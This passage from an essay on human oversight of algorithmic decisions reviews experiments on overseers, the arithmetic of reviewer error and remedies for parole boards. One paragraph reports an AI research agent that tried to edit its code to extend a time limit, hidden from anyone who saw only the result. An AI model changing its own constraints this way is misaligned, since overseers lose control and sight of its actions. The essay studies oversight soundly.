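Green's first step is too sweeping, though, because people do sometimes catch a machine's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the scores it had affected. They had other information about the families and had presumably seen that the scores did not fit. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions other successes. It also describes the researchers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard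 poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. These results suggest that overseers do best when they have information about the case that the machine lacks. They also support Green's remedy, because an agency can't tell in advance whether its overseers will catch errors.

AI agents make human oversight harder. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examined agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that users now delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent chooses how to reach the goal. They cite the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI tested in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the final result would not know that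 it had tried to change the limit.

Passi and Singh write that a pause button is of little use unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. They want builders to add deliberate friction, meaning points where a user can inspect or redirect the work, and they want deployers to give overseers time and authority. Otherwise users become the "moral crumple zones" that Yeung also warned of. Their evidence comes from agents, which do far more on their own than a parole-scoring tool, but their remark that reliable systems can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones applies to both.

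### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Lawmakers hope above all that human overseers will stop machines from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

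The researchers first had 528 other people, the "applicants", do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, knowing each one's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

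About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. The warning therefore failed to protect applicants, which is a problem for a law that relies on awareness of bias.

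However, the professionals often ignored the AI's advice, even though its prejudice still influenced their choices. When it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

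They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. Their data support this only in part, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices equally whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The fair AI neither removed human bias nor increased it.

The experiment may underestimate what overseers can do. Participants earned money for picking productive applicants but not for being fair, and they knew nothing about the applicants that the AI did not. The generic AI was also the more accurate of the two in the researchers' own checks. But real recruiters have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy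 Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends providing both.

### When a reviewer makes a good machine worse

Overseers can fail by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting right ones, and a reviewer who does both can leave more errors than the program would have made alone. Suppose that a program makes yes-or-no decisions in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 50 of those errors but also overrides 8 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 72 new errors. Her review raises the total from 100 errors to 122.

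Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. She reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e), or w < c × e / (1 − e)

The better the machine, the fewer wrong overrides she can afford. If she always corrects half of its errors, the limits are as follows.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Wrong overrides must stay below |
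|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.5% |

For yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, 50 of her 122 overrides, or 41 per cent, are right.

She could try to override less often, but she would then miss more errors too. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to detecting a faint signal, and the standard mathematics of signal detection shows how much she could gain. Suppose that her suspicion of an output varies along a bell curve, and that it is higher on average when the machine is wrong. Let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If she corrects half the errors and wrongly overrides 8 per cent of correct outputs, d is about 1.4. She makes the fewest errors if she overrides only when her suspicion is at least t standard deviations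 above its average for correct outputs, where

t = d / 2 + ln((1 − e) / e) / d

If the machine errs in 10 per cent of cases, t is about 2.3. She then corrects only 19 of the 100 errors but spoils only 11 correct outputs, which leaves about 91 errors instead of 122. If the machine errs in 2 per cent of cases, she overrides almost nothing under the same formula and prevents about one error in 7,500 cases. To be useful beside a better machine, she has to get better at telling its errors from its correct outputs, not just more careful about when to speak up.

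Counting errors also treats them all as equal. In the first example, the reviewer would still do more good than harm if the average error she corrected was at least 1.44 times as bad as the average error she introduced. A board member who mostly catches refusals that would have kept someone in prison for years might meet that standard.

Choosing which cases she reviews also helps. Suppose the program flags the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The same reviewer, correcting half of the errors and wrongly overriding 8 per cent of the correct outputs, repairs 30 cases and spoils about 11, so total errors fall to about 81. But nobody checks the other 40 errors, which the program made with higher confidence. A reviewer who sees only difficult cases also loses touch with ordinary ones, a problem similar to one Bainbridge described.

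### Judging the case before seeing the score

Having a reviewer write down her own decision before she sees the machine's is the simplest design that could both improve her judgement and keep her in practice. This might help because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, someone who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Reading the file first lets her form a view that can conflict with the score.

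In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think first, including this one, reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than simply explaining the advice did, though people liked these designs less. But in a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, when they recorded a provisional answer first. The design can therefore raise both c and w, which by the arithmetic above may do more harm than good. It also takes time, and institutions often buy the machine to save time.

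Regular work without the machine is a stronger form of practice. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who often let their minds wander during automated flight tended to do worse at these tasks. If judges or parole board members are similar, occasional unaided cases will help only when they think the cases through.

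Nobody seems to have tested how much unaided work keeps a decision-maker in practice. Such work can harm the people whose cases the machine would have decided better. Forming an opinion before she sees the machine's score avoids most of that harm, because she can still correct herself afterward.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

Airport screeners look at a great many bags for each one that contains a weapon, and people are bad at finding rare things. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Many airports therefore counter inattention with software that inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. This makes threats seem less rare and gives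 her immediate feedback, which she would otherwise almost never get.

An institution could do the same with wrong machine outputs, though planting them in daily review is mostly a proposal. The closest evidence on decision support is research, cited by Sterz and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later.

Planting errors can also increase false alarms. In Wolfe's later experiments, making targets more common mainly made people more willing to say they saw one, whether or not it was there. A false alarm at an airport means a few minutes' delay while someone opens the bag, but in parole it could mean a wrong override that keeps a harmless person in prison. Planted errors therefore suit reviewers who accept nearly everything. The reviewer in the example, who already overrides too much, would probably get worse.

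### Checking overrides against what happened

An institution can target these designs properly only if it knows how often its reviewers are right. It could find out by recording each machine output, each human decision and the eventual result. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides in this way to detect human bias and improve the system.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang showed that human overrides can be checked against outcomes. They compared American bail judges' overrides of an algorithm with what defendants did after release. One judge in ten did better than the algorithm, while most overrides by the other judges were no better than random. A court with such records could ask what the best judges noticed and teach it to the rest, or let only some judges override the algorithm. It is less certain that judges would improve if they saw their own records, since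 the people in the Parliament Magazine experiment did not learn from repeated rounds.

A log can also discourage good overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they disagree with a machine may stop disagreeing. In Nevada, a disagreement would also have triggered an investigation. An institution could reduce this pressure by asking reviewers for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the machine, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

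A single outcome is also poor evidence of whether a decision was right. If a board releases ten people who each have a 20 per cent risk, it should expect two to reoffend, and neither release was necessarily a mistake. It takes many overrides to show whether a member's judgement adds anything. Some overrides don't dispute the forecast, as when a member accepts that a prisoner has a 25 per cent risk but releases him because he is dying. A later arrest wouldn't show that she was wrong, so the board should log disagreement about the risk separately from disagreement about what to do given that risk.

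### Reporting mistakes without blame

People will not report errors if they expect punishment for them. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, though crimes and accidents are not covered.

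Aviation has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. The number of reports doesn't measure safety. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital wards had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to mention them. An agency that rewarded managers for low numbers would discourage staff from reporting errors.

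People harmed by a mistake want someone to answer for it, but protecting the person who reports it need not protect the decision. A board could promise not to discipline a member who reports that she misread a score, and still owe the prisoner an explanation and a new hearing. Passi and Singh similarly want deployers of AI agents to have independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures.

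### Interfaces that show a machine can be wrong

Heßler wants AI's errors to be visible. A designer could help by showing a risk score as "30 of 100 people with similar files reoffended and 70 did not", along with a few past cases that the program got wrong. This display might also weaken the idea of the faulty human.

Her proposal has a sound purpose, but evidence on similar designs is mixed. Sterz and colleagues report that showing a machine's confidence has had inconsistent effects, and Gaube and colleagues say that explanations don't guarantee understanding. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the machine after seeing it err, even though it was the better forecaster. Anyone who makes machine errors visible should therefore make human errors equally visible, or people may learn about the machine's errors but not about human ones.

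Another design uses the machine's uncertainty to divide decisions between it and a person. The machine produces a set of possible answers, large enough to include the correct one in, say, 95 per cent of cases. If the set contains one answer, the machine decides, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. In parole, the board would hear only the cases where the set contained both "release" and "refuse". But the 95 per cent is an average, and the set may include the correct answer much less often for an unusual group of prisoners. Susienka would also object that a prisoner whose set contained only one answer would never get a human decision.

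### Decisions that someone can undo

Wiener worried about processes that people cannot interrupt in time. An institution can make its decisions easier to reverse, so that errors do less harm before people find them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output, but changing a record in a computer does not undo the effects a decision has already had, such as the year a person lost before their dismissal was reversed.

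For reversal to work, the institution has to schedule a second review, because the people who lose most from an error may be unable to ask for one. The second reviewer should also judge the case before learning the first decision, or she may simply confirm it. This takes staff time and leaves people unsure of the outcome for longer. The idea is familiar from court appeals, but scheduled review of machine decisions seems not to have been tested directly.

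### Exercises in reflection

Practice and feedback improve forecasts more than they improve judgements about what matters. Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez argued in 2025 that AI support can erode people's skills and also shift their values without their noticing. They propose defining the machine's role carefully, adding "defeaters" and helping people reflect. A defeater is a sign that a person's usual reason for trusting something does not hold, such as a notice that the program has seen few files like this one. Their argument is philosophical and includes no experiment.

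Silvia Crafa and Teresa Scantamburlo (2025) tried out "moral exercises" meant to develop the virtues that overseers need. They ran three pilot studies, with a company, a team of AI researchers and a group of students. The pilots explored how people responded to the exercises but did not establish whether anyone became better at overseeing a machine. Such exercises require little beyond time, but an institution could easily hold a yearly workshop and change nothing else.

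### What a parole board could do

A board considering a risk score could start with the test that follows from Green's argument. Its members would review the program's outputs for old files of released prisoners, and the board would count how often they corrected wrong outputs and how often they overrode correct ones. The test needs many files. If members wrongly override 8 per cent of 90 correct outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14 per cent, which is too wide a range to show whether they are below the limit of 5.6 per cent. With 900 correct outputs and the same 8 per cent, the range narrows to about 6 to 10 per cent, and the board would know that its members were over the limit.

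If members passed, the board could build the other designs into its work.

| Design | What the board would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Each member records a view before seeing the score | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
| Unaided practice | Members regularly judge old files without a score | Pilots' skills tested, but not this remedy |
| Planted errors | Some old files carry a deliberately wrong score | Used in baggage screening, untested in parole |
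| Override log | A statistician compares overrides with later arrests each year | Shown to be feasible with bail records |
| Blame-free reports | Members report misread scores to an outside body | Long used in aviation, effect hard to isolate |
| Visible fallibility | The screen shows past errors by the program and the board | Similar displays tested, with mixed results |
| Reversible decisions | New members rehear refusals after three months | Proposed |
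| Reflection | Members discuss what level of risk justifies refusal | Proposed, with small pilots of related exercises |

Planted errors should stay out of live cases, because a wrong score that a member failed to catch could keep someone in prison. Planting them in old files avoids that risk, and members can also use old files to practice unaided. Members would need to see the old files mixed in with current ones and learn which were old only after deciding.

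Deciding before seeing the machine's output would be the most useful first step, because it also produces data. The board would have a human judgement, a machine output and a final decision for every case, and could compare all three for the prisoners it released. It still could not tell from these records which prisoners it had wrongly refused, a problem with every parole system since Burgess. If the board assigned cases to members at random, it could at least see whether the more lenient members' extra releases led to many more crimes. If they did not, the stricter members were probably refusing people who could safely have been released.

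Recording a first view at five extra minutes per case adds about 83 hours for every 1,000 cases, and reviewing overrides and rehearing refusals takes more time still. A board that adopted the score to clear its backlog would be tempted to drop these steps first. A person would then still sign each decision, but the board could not tell whether her involvement made the decisions better or worse.
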